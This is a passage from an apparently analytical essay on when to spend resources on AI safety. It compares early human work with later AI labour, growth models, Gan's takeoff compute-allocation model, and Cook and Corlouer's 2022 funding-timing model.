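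In that paper, L stands for people who work alongside the AI. To apply the formula to early work, a modeller must also assume that those people gained their knowledge beforehand and couldn't have gained it fast enough during crunch time. The last row of the table uses this assumption, with σ = 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated. The final column is for a funder who can split a fund of 100 between human work now and AI work later, when the same sum in today's money buys 100 times as much work.

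| How early and late work combine | Gain from 10% more early work, with 1,000 units of late work | The same, with 100,000 units | Best spending on early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0 |
| Square root of product | 4.9% | 4.9% | 50 |
| Some tasks only humans can do | 5.3% | 9.9% | 53 |

If the model adds early and late work together, the funder buys whichever is cheaper, so cheap AI labour means saving the whole fund for later. If the model multiplies them, half the fund goes to early work whether late money buys twice as much or a million times as much. The price and the interest rate do not affect the split, just as the interest rate did not under logarithmic returns. If some tasks need humans, cheaper AI labour is a reason to spend more on early work. The best amount to spend early rises from 10 when early and late work cost the same to 92 when late money buys 10,000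 times as much.

So two funders can agree on how cheap AI researchers will be and draw opposite conclusions from it. But multiplying early and late work doesn't necessarily make a strong case for early work. The figure of 50 comes from giving both equal exponents. If early work has an exponent of 0.1 and late work 0.9, the funder should spend 10 on early work instead of 50, and 10% more early work raises output by only 1%.

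### Saving for crunch time

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra discussed in detail the plan to rely on late AI labour. She had been considering it for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. More than 80% of the funder's grant money went to salaries. She said that if AI became better than most of the people it funded, the money should mostly go to AI labour instead. The interviewer asked her about the extreme version, in which the funder holds billions of dollars until crunch time and then spends them very quickly on computing power.

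Cotra said the plan needs a window of perhaps six months to a year in which AI is very useful for safety research and still controllable, and people have to notice they are in it. It fails if AI becomes superintelligent within weeks, or if the first powerful systems are good at AI research and little else. Her best guess at how it would fail was that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers, under pressure from competitors, might put only 100 of them on safety.

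An outside funder may find that the leading company won't sell its best systems, or that the price of computing power has jumped just when the funder wants to buy. Cotra suggested owning chips or shares in chip makers, which would rise in value along with that price. In an additive model, these risks have to be very large to change the plan. If late money buys 100 times as much research as early money, a funder who wants the largest expected total should still save everything when the chance of being able to buy is only 2%. I doubt many funders would do that, which suggests that few of them hold a purely additive view.

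Cotra called late AI labour a prediction to plan around, not a guarantee. She said it will often be best to specialise now in what AI will be worst at then, such as building stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time however good the AI is. Her position is roughly additive for tasks that AI will do well, but the stockpiles are closer to Soares's serial chunks.

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov replied to the crunch-time view by arguing that a research agenda can still guide the AIs that later do research, even if humans have no hope of finishing it. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what matters. He thinks this applies especially to theoretical work, which has few uses in the short term.

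In Nesov's argument, early work multiplies the useful output of later AI research, but the size of the gain depends on how poor the AI's judgment would otherwise be. Suppose half of all AI research would go in useful directions without guidance, and early human work raises that to 60%. Total useful research then rises by 20%, however large the AI workforce is. If 95% of the research would have gone in useful directions anyway, early work can add at most about 5%.

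One commenter accepted the argument but thought it changed what early researchers should do. The commenter argued that leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI workforce studies, so an agenda they don't respect may never be given any of that workforce, and that engineering-heavy projects should wait until engineering is cheap. Another commenter guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten, and warned that a mistaken agenda could lead a huge workforce in the wrong direction, in which case the multiplier would be less than one.

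A commenter replying to Gietelink Oldenziel asked a different question, about which early work to do. To get AI to solve some problem in the future, a researcher could study that problem now and become a better supervisor, or could work on methods for overseeing AI in general. The commenter expected general oversight methods to help more, because they would let people use more powerful systems safely, and on every problem at once. Both kinds of early work multiply late work, so the multiplicative form is a reason to start early but not a reason to choose one over the other.

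### Can AI do the safety research?

AI companies differ in how much they rely on late automation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats automation as a way to accelerate safety research, not as the main goal, and contrasts this with OpenAI's focus on automating the research. Google DeepMind is willing to leave some risks for later because it expects people to foresee them in time if safety research speeds up along with AI. This reasoning assumes that p is well above zero, since adding workers does not speed up serial work.

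Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, is unsolved but "increasingly looks solvable" (*Alignment is not solved*). He hopes that trustworthy AI researchers could put thousands of researcher-years into the problem in a few months. In a model, this works only if research effort enters as a sum with a high p, so that a large late workforce can replace early years of work.

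Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, have tried this on one problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they asked AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The team wrote that, in principle, thousands of agents could compress months of human research into hours.

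That extrapolation assumes p is close to 1, but some of the team's own results suggest otherwise. Agents left to choose their own directions soon converged on a few, such as having the model train on its own answers. Agents that were each assigned a different starting direction improved faster and reached a higher final score, which seems to fit a model that multiplies direction and labour better than one that adds them. One of the best methods also gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study of ten known failures, warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

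Joe Carlsmith divides the field along similar lines in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He is optimistic about experimental work because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Conceptual work is harder to check because often people can only test it by thinking about it. But he expects automated experimental researchers to help a great deal in automating the rest. His functional form has two stages, with easier, parallel work first and then harder work that builds on it. It favours late work if the window is long enough for both stages.

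The most detailed case for doubt comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even AI researchers that don't sabotage their work could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Nobody can safely test whether a very powerful system would do serious harm, so researchers must judge from indirect evidence, and human judgment about such evidence is systematically flawed. Training AI to satisfy human reviewers concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

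Bowkis and colleagues' point about correlation affects how much a larger workforce can help. AI researchers with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ, then n studies together are as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 studies are as informative as 9.9 independent ones, and no number of studies can be more informative than 10 independent ones. This ceiling is like Trammell's, but it limits evidence instead of speed. It can also do more damage, because a developer who counts 1,000 studies as independent will be far too confident. More late work can therefore hurt in the case Bowkis and colleagues describe, although it never does in the additive and multiplicative models.

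*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. That forecast assumes that productivity in safety research rises with AI capability. The paper argues instead that structural barriers are the main obstacle and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. In a timing model, that capacity would be an early input that multiplies the effect of late labour. If building it also takes years, some of that work would be serial in Soares's sense.

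In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) forecasts how soon AI will take on different kinds of alignment work. Writing in March, he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to make researchers perhaps twice as productive at turning a vague worry into a precise question, with no larger jump within 18 months. The last work to be automated would be judging which directions matter. He argues that good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets cheaper, so funders should stop paying people to carry out specified work and invest in people with good judgment. He also named developments that could upset the forecast, such as new ways to check claims about alignment.

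Africa's form is close to the one in the last row of the table, with a human share of tasks that shrinks over time. But even if human judgment is highly valuable at crunch time, that is a reason to spend early only if judgment takes years to develop. If a bright newcomer could acquire it in a few months with an AI tutor, the funder could save the money and hire the newcomer later.

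## Why growth models delay safety effort and models of a short AI takeoff bring it forward

The reference funder has already set money aside for safety. Two other families of models instead cover how a whole society or AI company should divide its resources between safety and everything else. In economists' growth models, which span decades or centuries, the share of effort going to safety rises over time. In the economist Li Gan's model of an 18-month AI takeoff, safety's share falls relative to the share serving customers.

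### Richer societies buy more safety

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, research shifts towards safety in both models as society grows richer, if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough.

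A small model with functions that are common in this literature shows how fast is enough. Let c be consumption and g the output of safety work. Utility and the yearly hazard of catastrophe are

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η)

hazard = k c^a g^(−b).

As in the formula for philanthropic spending, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When η is above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, however rich people become. The exponent a measures how much consumption adds to the danger, b measures how much safety work reduces it, and k is a constant.

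Raising consumption by 1% adds about 0.01 × c^(1−η) to utility. Raising safety output by 1% saves about 0.01 × b × hazard × V, where V is the value of surviving. Now suppose technology doubles both kinds of output while the shares of effort stay the same. The first amount changes by a factor of 2^(1−η) and the second by 2^(a−b), because V hardly changes once utility is near its ceiling. Safety therefore gains on consumption when

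η > 1 + b − a.

If consumption adds to the danger, that cost grows at the same rate as the benefit of safety work and also favours safety.

The table shows a society that starts by putting 10% of its effort into safety and becomes ten times as productive, with a = 0 and b = 1.

| Curvature η | Safety share after tenfold growth |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 24% |

The growth models therefore imply that safety's share should rise only when η is large compared with b, and should fall otherwise.

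Aschenbrenner found that "with moderate parameters" risk first rises and then falls. Early on, people have technology that can destroy them but are not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but brings the safer period closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that if any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. Another reason, given in an earlier version of the paper (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), is that faster progress leaves less time at each level of technology.

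Jones later applied similar tools to AI, studying when AI progress should continue and when it should stop (2024) and how much to spend on reducing the risk (2025). A simple calculation shows how much the answer to the first question depends on curvature. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop AI progress at any time and keep the consumption they have reached, and today they value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If they care only about their lives after stopping, the best plan with η = 1 is to continue for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With η = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4.4%.

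In these models, a single planner weighs consumption against safety. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of falling behind a rival can drive people to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how strong this effect could be. Three competing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, while a rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months. If the objection is right, growing wealth alone won't produce the later rise in safety spending.

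The growth models' reason for waiting also does not apply to the reference funder, who has no consumption to give up, but it does apply to governments and companies, for which safety competes with other uses of the same resources.

### Gan's model of the takeoff

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab running at full speed with no regulation uses 50% of its computing power, or compute, for research that makes AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

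Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S):

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

State hazard again builds up over time, and step hazard builds up with each advance. Raising S by one unit cuts both by 63%, and raising it by 0.69 halves them. When safety gets its usual 5% of the lab's compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A larger share speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share from 5% to 100% would therefore increase the rate of learning only 2.7-fold.

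A regulator chooses the shares to minimise the total hazard. Customers can lose at most a set share of the services they would have received during the takeoff, 11.5% in the main case. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The value of services at each moment is the square root of customers' compute times the quality of the model, which rises tenfold over the takeoff.

### Knowledge is worth the hazard still ahead

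A(t) is the total hazard from month t to the end of the takeoff. If the lab adds 0.01 units of knowledge in month t, the hazard is about 1% lower at every moment afterwards, because e^(−0.01) is about 0.99 and the knowledge does not fade. This lowers the total hazard by about 1% of A(t), so for small additions, the reduction per unit of knowledge is A(t).

At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Adding 0.01 units of knowledge on the first day reduces the total hazard by 0.0139 and the chance of catastrophe by about 0.35 percentage points. By month 15, a quarter of the hazard has passed, so adding the same knowledge reduces the hazard by 0.0104, and on the last day it makes no difference.

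The same A appeared earlier in Gan's rule for a short pause. In the reference example, the value of research also depends on the chance that arrival is still to come, which falls by 6% a year from the start. In the takeoff model, by contrast, the value of knowledge hardly changes for most of the takeoff, because nearly all of the danger comes late.

### Why safety's share falls

On the best plan, moving a little compute from customers to safety must neither help nor hurt. With square roots on both sides, this condition gives

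safety share / customer share = constant × (Aσ/B)².

Here σ is the productivity of safety research, meaning how much knowledge a month of research adds at the usual share. B is the discounted value customers would get from the lab's whole stock of compute. The ratio falls if less hazard remains or if compute becomes more valuable to customers.

The ratio can never rise if σ is constant, compute grows at least twice as fast as the discount rate, and no limit on the shares is binding (Proposition 4 of the paper). Compute grows at a continuous rate of 11.6% a month. The square root halves that rate, and discounting subtracts another quarter of a percentage point, so B grows by at least 5.5% a month. Because the formula squares B, the ratio falls by at least 10.46% a month. Better models and the shrinking hazard ahead make it fall faster.

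The full-speed path shows roughly how much each part contributes. Over the first 15 months, A falls to 75% of its initial value, while B rises 4.1-fold, mostly because compute grows 5.7-fold. The ratio therefore falls to (0.75/4.1)², or about 3% of its initial value. If A had stayed constant, the ratio would still have fallen to 6%. So until the last few months, safety's share falls mainly because customers can make better use of compute later, and only partly because there is less danger left for knowledge to reduce.

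If customers give up all the extra compute, the best twelve-stage plan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety. The share falls to its minimum of 5% around month 15, halfway through the rise in capability. This plan leaves a 51.0% chance of catastrophe, compared with 57.7% for the best constant share possible with compute given up by customers. The amount of safety compute falls much less than the share does, because by month 15 the lab has 5.7 times as much compute as at the start. At that point, 5% equals 29% of the original stock, only a little less than the opening third.

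### Changing the assumptions

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* attributes its difference from the growth models to three modelling choices. The next table shows the estimated effect of changing each one on the ratio of safety to customer compute. The estimates use the paper's equations, keep the timing of the takeoff hazard as it is at full speed and hold the customers' share fixed.

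| Assumptions | Ratio at month 15, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 3 |
| Most danger comes after the takeoff | 5 |
| Safety learning depends on the amount of compute | 19 |
| Services have logarithmic value | 61 |
| The last two changes together | 347 |

A unit of service value counts the same in the regulator's budget at every date, however well served customers already are. In a growth model, extra consumption is worth less to richer people. The square root in the paper's service value is equivalent to η = 0.5, and a logarithm to η = 1. By the same estimate, the ratio would rise over the first 15 months if η were above about 1.1. The paper's square root is below that threshold, whereas growth models that use a high η are above it.

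There is a little evidence about this curvature. The paper cites estimates that short-run demand for language-model output has a price elasticity just above one, which would make the value of services almost logarithmic. Demand may respond more to price over longer periods. If the short-run estimates are right, the baseline greatly overstates how fast safety's share should fall.

The assumption that danger ends with the takeoff matters less. In one variant, the final system stays as dangerous per month as it was at the end of the takeoff, apart from the effect of continued growth in knowledge. About 82% of the total hazard then comes after the takeoff, so the remaining hazard falls by only about 18% during it. This slows the fall in safety's share but can't reverse it on its own.

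In the baseline, safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Researchers learn no more from five per cent of the lab's compute at the end of the takeoff than at the start, although it runs eight times as many experiments. This assumption would suit research limited by people's time better than research limited by chips. If learning instead grows with the square root of the amount, compute growth raises the value of safety and customer compute equally. The ratio is then no longer guaranteed to fall by 10.46% a month, but it still falls because models improve and the hazard ahead shrinks.

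Neither logarithmic services nor learning from the amount of compute reverses the result alone, but together they make the ratio more than triple by month 15 (last row of the table). Changing one assumption at a time would miss this effect.

### More productive research later

The baseline also keeps σ constant, although better AI may make safety research more productive. If productivity rises exponentially with capability, it must rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff for safety's share to rise relative to customers'. This threshold is the square root of 10, where 10 is the factor by which better models raise the value of customers' compute.

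The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because productivity must also rise fast enough to outweigh the growth of compute and the decline in the remaining hazard. With the hazard of the full-speed path, productivity would have to rise about 16-fold before the ratio went up at any date. The paper tests a threefold rise, which is too small to reverse the result.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) favours slowing down late in the takeoff, arguing that time is more valuable then because the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AIs can help with alignment. This is a claim about the pace of development, and a lab could in principle do much of its safety work early and still slow down late. But if AI researchers made safety work 20 or 50 times as productive, as some of the forecasts of late AI labour imply, Gan's equation would also put more of it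 late.

### When a limit on risk requires early learning

The AI Futures Project also proposes a limit, such as 1%, on the existential risk a company may create each month. In a paper on risk ceilings, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both such a limit and that no milestone will be more than 12 months late.

The paper's ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times as high. The lab therefore needs ln 57, or about 4.05 units of knowledge, before it reaches that system. If it put all its compute into safety research, it would learn 0.236 units a month and need 17.2 months.

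The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for the takeoff and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet both the deadline and the safety requirement, even if all 30 months went to safety research.

This calculation gives the amount of knowledge the lab needs, but not when the lab should acquire it. Learning early matters because the ceiling applies every month. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.1, and pausing after that can't undo the violation.

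One plan that works is to spend the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follow the full-speed path a year late. Compute quadruples during the wait, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan satisfies both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value, and at exactly 0.69 times it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

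Rivals may find it hard to sustain a pause this long. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries can support a voluntary pause for up to 18.9 months. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats could advance faster, leaving the other less time to respond.

Learning first is harder to justify if early research is less productive than later research or loses value. If half of the knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff, the same plan needs productivity to be 1.07 times the assumed level, instead of 0.69 times. Gan also compares start dates for a 12-month pause that redirects the compute for capability research to safety, though this comparison ignores the ceiling.

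| Productivity by the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Neither change alone makes waiting much better. With both changes, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, but starting immediately loses only about three points. Losing knowledge does much more harm than timing the pause badly.

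The ceiling can also require a later pause. In the last row's case with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy both conditions. A year of research that starts earlier would produce too little knowledge that still protects against the final systems, and after month 15.8 the hazard has already passed the ceiling. The best start is then month 13.5, more than four months later than without a ceiling.

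### Fitting the model to judgements

Gan's 18-month takeoff and 75% risk come from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project also put the risk at about 40% under regulation based on companies' safety cases. It gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and stressed that it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Gan instead takes 40% to be the risk with a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stands still, and solves for the research productivity that gives this risk. The early system adds only 0.018 of hazard during the pause. A 40% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.511, so the year of research must cut the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. This requires a research productivity of 8.3% a month, which is the baseline value.

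This fit shows how productive safety research would have to be if the judgements were right and the equations held, but it isn't evidence that safety research is that productive, because the judgement that a pause would help so much already assumes it. If the pause would leave a 40% risk, as judged, the best twelve-stage plan leaves 51%. That rises to 58% if the pause would leave 50%, and falls to 43% if it would leave 30%.

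The advice on timing depends much less on these judgements. Given the chosen equations, the fall of at least 10.46% a month depends only on the growth of compute and the discount rate, so it would be the same if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5%. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the minimum fall would be 5.1% a month.

Accepting both judgements, a 75% risk without a pause and 40% with one, does rule out some equations. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers a case in which the hazard before safety knowledge is the same at every capability level and advances add no danger. Going slower then only lengthens the time at risk, so a pause could never reduce the risk from 75% to 40%.

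Many other forms fit both numbers, and choosing between them sometimes makes little difference. The baseline puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the rise in capability. When Gan puts either half or nine tenths of the hazard there and refits the model, the best twelve-stage plan still leaves a risk of about 51%.

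## Numerical models with many adjustable parameters

A model that combines interest, decay, influence, competition and an uncertain arrival date is soon too complicated to solve by hand. Cook and Corlouer wrote down such a model in October 2022 and published a notebook that finds the best schedule for any inputs a user enters. It still seems to be the most detailed public timing model for AI safety funding. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is newer and just as formal, but it allocates a lab's compute rather than funding. The one later model for donors, which Dickens published in May 2026, is much simpler.

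### The equations

A single funder spends x_R a year on research and x_I a year on influence. Research here means the ability to make AGI go well for someone who fully controls the system. Influence means control over how developers build it, whether through personal contacts or through laws. In notation close to that of the reference example, the stocks of money, research and influence follow

dM/dt = r(t)M − x_R − x_I

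dR/dt = x_R^(p_R) R^(a_R) − d_R R

dI/dt = c(t) x_I^(p_I) I^(a_I) − d_I I

The parameters p_R and p_I are parallelisation exponents, and d_R and d_I are decay rates. The exponents a_R and a_I describe how the existing stock affects the price of adding to it. Research gets cheaper as it accumulates if a_R is positive, and more expensive if a_R is negative. The factor c(t) shrinks over time as other groups compete to influence AI developers.

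Research and influence combine into an index of preparedness, which determines the chance of success:

S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 the index is a weighted average, while at very negative values the scarcer stock limits everything. Q is an S-curve that reaches 50% at S₀, and l sets its steepness. The funder maximises

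U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−δt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI's arrival and δ is a discount rate for other disasters that would make the work useless. Money left over when AGI arrives has no value.

The reference funder buys 60 units of research on the first day, but this funder can't. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 and money in millions of dollars, spending $400 million evenly over a year buys about 6 units of research, while spending it in one month buys about 1. Because faster spending buys less research, the model's recommendations are percentages per year rather than a large first purchase.

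### About forty guesses

Users can set around 40 parameters. The published values are Cook's own guesses, some of them made after only about five minutes' thought.

| Input | Guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed to AI risk | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of that money at first | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Growth in the long run | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Discount rate δ | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |
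| Exponent on research spending, p_R | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Exponent on influence spending, p_I | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research, a_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence, a_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |

The notebook models the arrival date by fitting a log-normal curve to two points that the user supplies. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. No log-normal curve fits all three points exactly, so the user has to leave one out. Fitting the first two gives about a 9% chance of AGI within three years, and fitting the last two gives about 13%.

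### What the model advised in 2022

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, and how much the best schedule raises U compared with spending a constant 2% on research and 2% on influence. It shows a range where their text gives more than one figure for the share.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
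|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 25% | 25%, gain 37.6% | 18%, gain 18.4% | 15%, gain 11.8% |
| Medium, 10% | 30%, gain 39.3% | 12%, gain 14.9% | 10%, gain 12.0% |
| Hard, 4% | 35%, gain 12.3% | 6–8%, gain 5.85% | 5–9%, gain 1.55% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 15% would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. They are also lower bounds, because the solver doesn't always find the best schedule. The authors estimated that funders at the time were spending at most 3% a year, which was below the recommended rate in every case.

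Shorter timelines raise spending at every level of difficulty. Greater difficulty speeds up spending if the median timeline is 2030 but slows it if the median is 2040 or 2050.

The S-curve probably explains the reversal. The easy, medium and hard settings differ in both the starting chance of success and the curve's steepness, so reaching an even chance takes another 5.5, 22 or 64 units of preparedness, respectively. A rough calculation from the paper's figures for past spending gives a research stock of about 26 units in 2022. If preparedness consisted of research alone, spending $400 million a year would close those gaps in about 1, 4.5 and 15 years. A funder with a hard problem and a distant date has time to let the money grow first, but waiting is a poor choice with a median date only eight years away.

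The advice varies most in the hard row, from 35% a year down to about 5%, but choosing the right schedule helps least there because no affordable schedule is likely to succeed.

### A larger fund follows a different schedule

With a logarithmic function and no existing research, the reference funder spends 60% of its fund at once, whether the fund is 100 or 100 million. With an S-curve, the size of the fund matters because the curve has a fixed position. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with ten times the money spends at a much higher rate to reach the steep middle of the curve right away, while a funder with a tenth of the money saves to reach it later.

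The same S-curve can justify saving even when AGI is probably close. In one case, the median date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success starts at 0.1%, other risks are low and research can largely replace influence. The best plan is then to save for the possibility that AGI comes late, because only then would there be time to reach the steep part of the curve.

However, each extra dollar in the whole fund adds less value than the one before across the range tested, so the fund's value does not follow an S-curve. The best plan achieves a U of 0.092 with a tenth of the original $4 billion, 0.219 with half, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.668 with ten times as much. Returns probably diminish because the exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 make fast spending so inefficient.

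A higher interest rate on the fund raises the best spending rate in Cook and Corlouer's model, whereas it reduces immediate spending in the reference example. Interest makes the funder richer and later research cheaper, and in their model the first effect evidently matters more.

### Why serial and parallel research both favour early spending

Cook and Corlouer varied a_R to represent two kinds of field. At −0.5, research is "highly serial", because progress comes to depend on a few hard problems. At 0.5, it is "highly parallelizable", because early work splits the problem into pieces that more people can take on. The best spending rate was higher in both cases than at a_R = 0. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result surprising and left it for later work.

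The equations suggest an explanation. Ignore influence, drop the subscripts, and define a new quantity Z = R^(1 − a)/(1 − a). The research equation becomes

dZ/dt = x^p − (1 − a)d Z.

Existing research no longer affects the price. The exponent a now appears only in the decay rate and in the conversion from Z back to R. Doubling Z multiplies R by 1.6 when a is −0.5, by 2 when a is 0 and by 4 when a is 0.5, so a in effect controls how quickly returns diminish. No research in the model requires a minimum number of years, unlike Soares's 25-year pieces of work.

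In the "serial" case, returns to effort diminish faster, a change that raised the first purchase from 60 to 80 in the reference example. In the "parallelizable" case, the funder can reach the steep part of the S-curve sooner and behaves like one with a larger fund. Both mechanisms would push spending in the same direction. Expensive research could also shift money towards influence, which is best to buy early because competition keeps raising its price.

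It is hard to conclude more from this comparison without running the model again, because changing a_R also changes how much research a dollar buys today. At a stock of 26 units, the factor R^a is about 5 when a is 0.5 and about a fifth when a is −0.5. The funder may be responding to the new price level as much as to the trend in prices.

### The same authors' second model

Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model, in which the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and money. The funder can "crunch", turning this stock into direct work that loses value at 50% a year. Arrival dates and the discount rate are the same as before.

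In this model, it is best to crunch 5% to 10% of capacity a year if the median date is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. The main model's percentages for money are several times higher. The two sets of percentages measure different things, and capacity also grows faster than money, at a rate that falls from 40% a year to 20%. But part of the gap is to be expected from the earlier comparison of stocks and flows, because direct work that fades this fast is close to a flow.

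In all the results, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely arrival date. For a pure flow, this follows from the equations. The best plan raises spending as long as p(t)e^(rt) is rising. At the most likely date, p(t) is momentarily flat but capacity, e^(rt), is still growing, so spending peaks later. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

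### Trammell's criticism

Trammell thought the model was roughly on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which turns the problem into a game. Such games quickly become too hard to solve as a modeller adds detail. Trammell's example of a patient funder who waits while an impatient one pays is a simple such game.

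He also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", an optional period in which funders know that AGI is close and can spend some of their remaining money. Cook and Corlouer gave research spending an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, with no constant to convert between the two, so the comparison depends on the unit of money. If a funder spends $400 million a year, this buys 4.5 times as much research per year before the alarm as after it when spending is measured in millions of dollars, and 141 times as much when it is measured in dollars. In billions the ratio is 0.8, so spending after the alarm looks better.

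Cook agreed that the point about other funders was fair, but thought one big actor was a good enough approximation for a community with a shared goal. The project had begun with a narrower field, the risk of AI causing suffering on a vast scale, which had more or less one large funder. He responded to the point about units by saying that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later returns by a constant. In a later comment, he called the original version "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed corrected results.

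The error does affect the tests with an alarm. In those tests, being able to spend 10% of the money over six months raised U by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The alarm also unexpectedly raised spending beforehand. Both findings need recalculating.

### What has changed since 2022

The model's funding inputs soon went out of date. The authors attributed $32.3 billion to donors in the effective altruism movement. Of this, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Applying their 15% share for AI risk to the remainder gives about $2.3 billion, instead of $4 billion. Cook said he hoped to update the model for lower funding and shorter timelines.

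Since then, potential funding has grown greatly. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the major funders are heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen if leading labs lost 80% of their value. The 2022 model can't represent this exposure well because its interest rate doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AI shares rise as AGI approaches and fall when progress stalls, savings are largest in the futures with the least time to spend them.

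In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that such investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum, whereas money grows roughly fourfold in ten years with Cook and Corlouer's inputs. But higher returns alone wouldn't reproduce Forethought's conclusion that philanthropists should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Davidson also reject the assumption that AGI is a hard deadline for spending, and they expect AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck that now slows organisations. In the 2022 fire-alarm period, by contrast, doubling the money buys only 3.5% more research.

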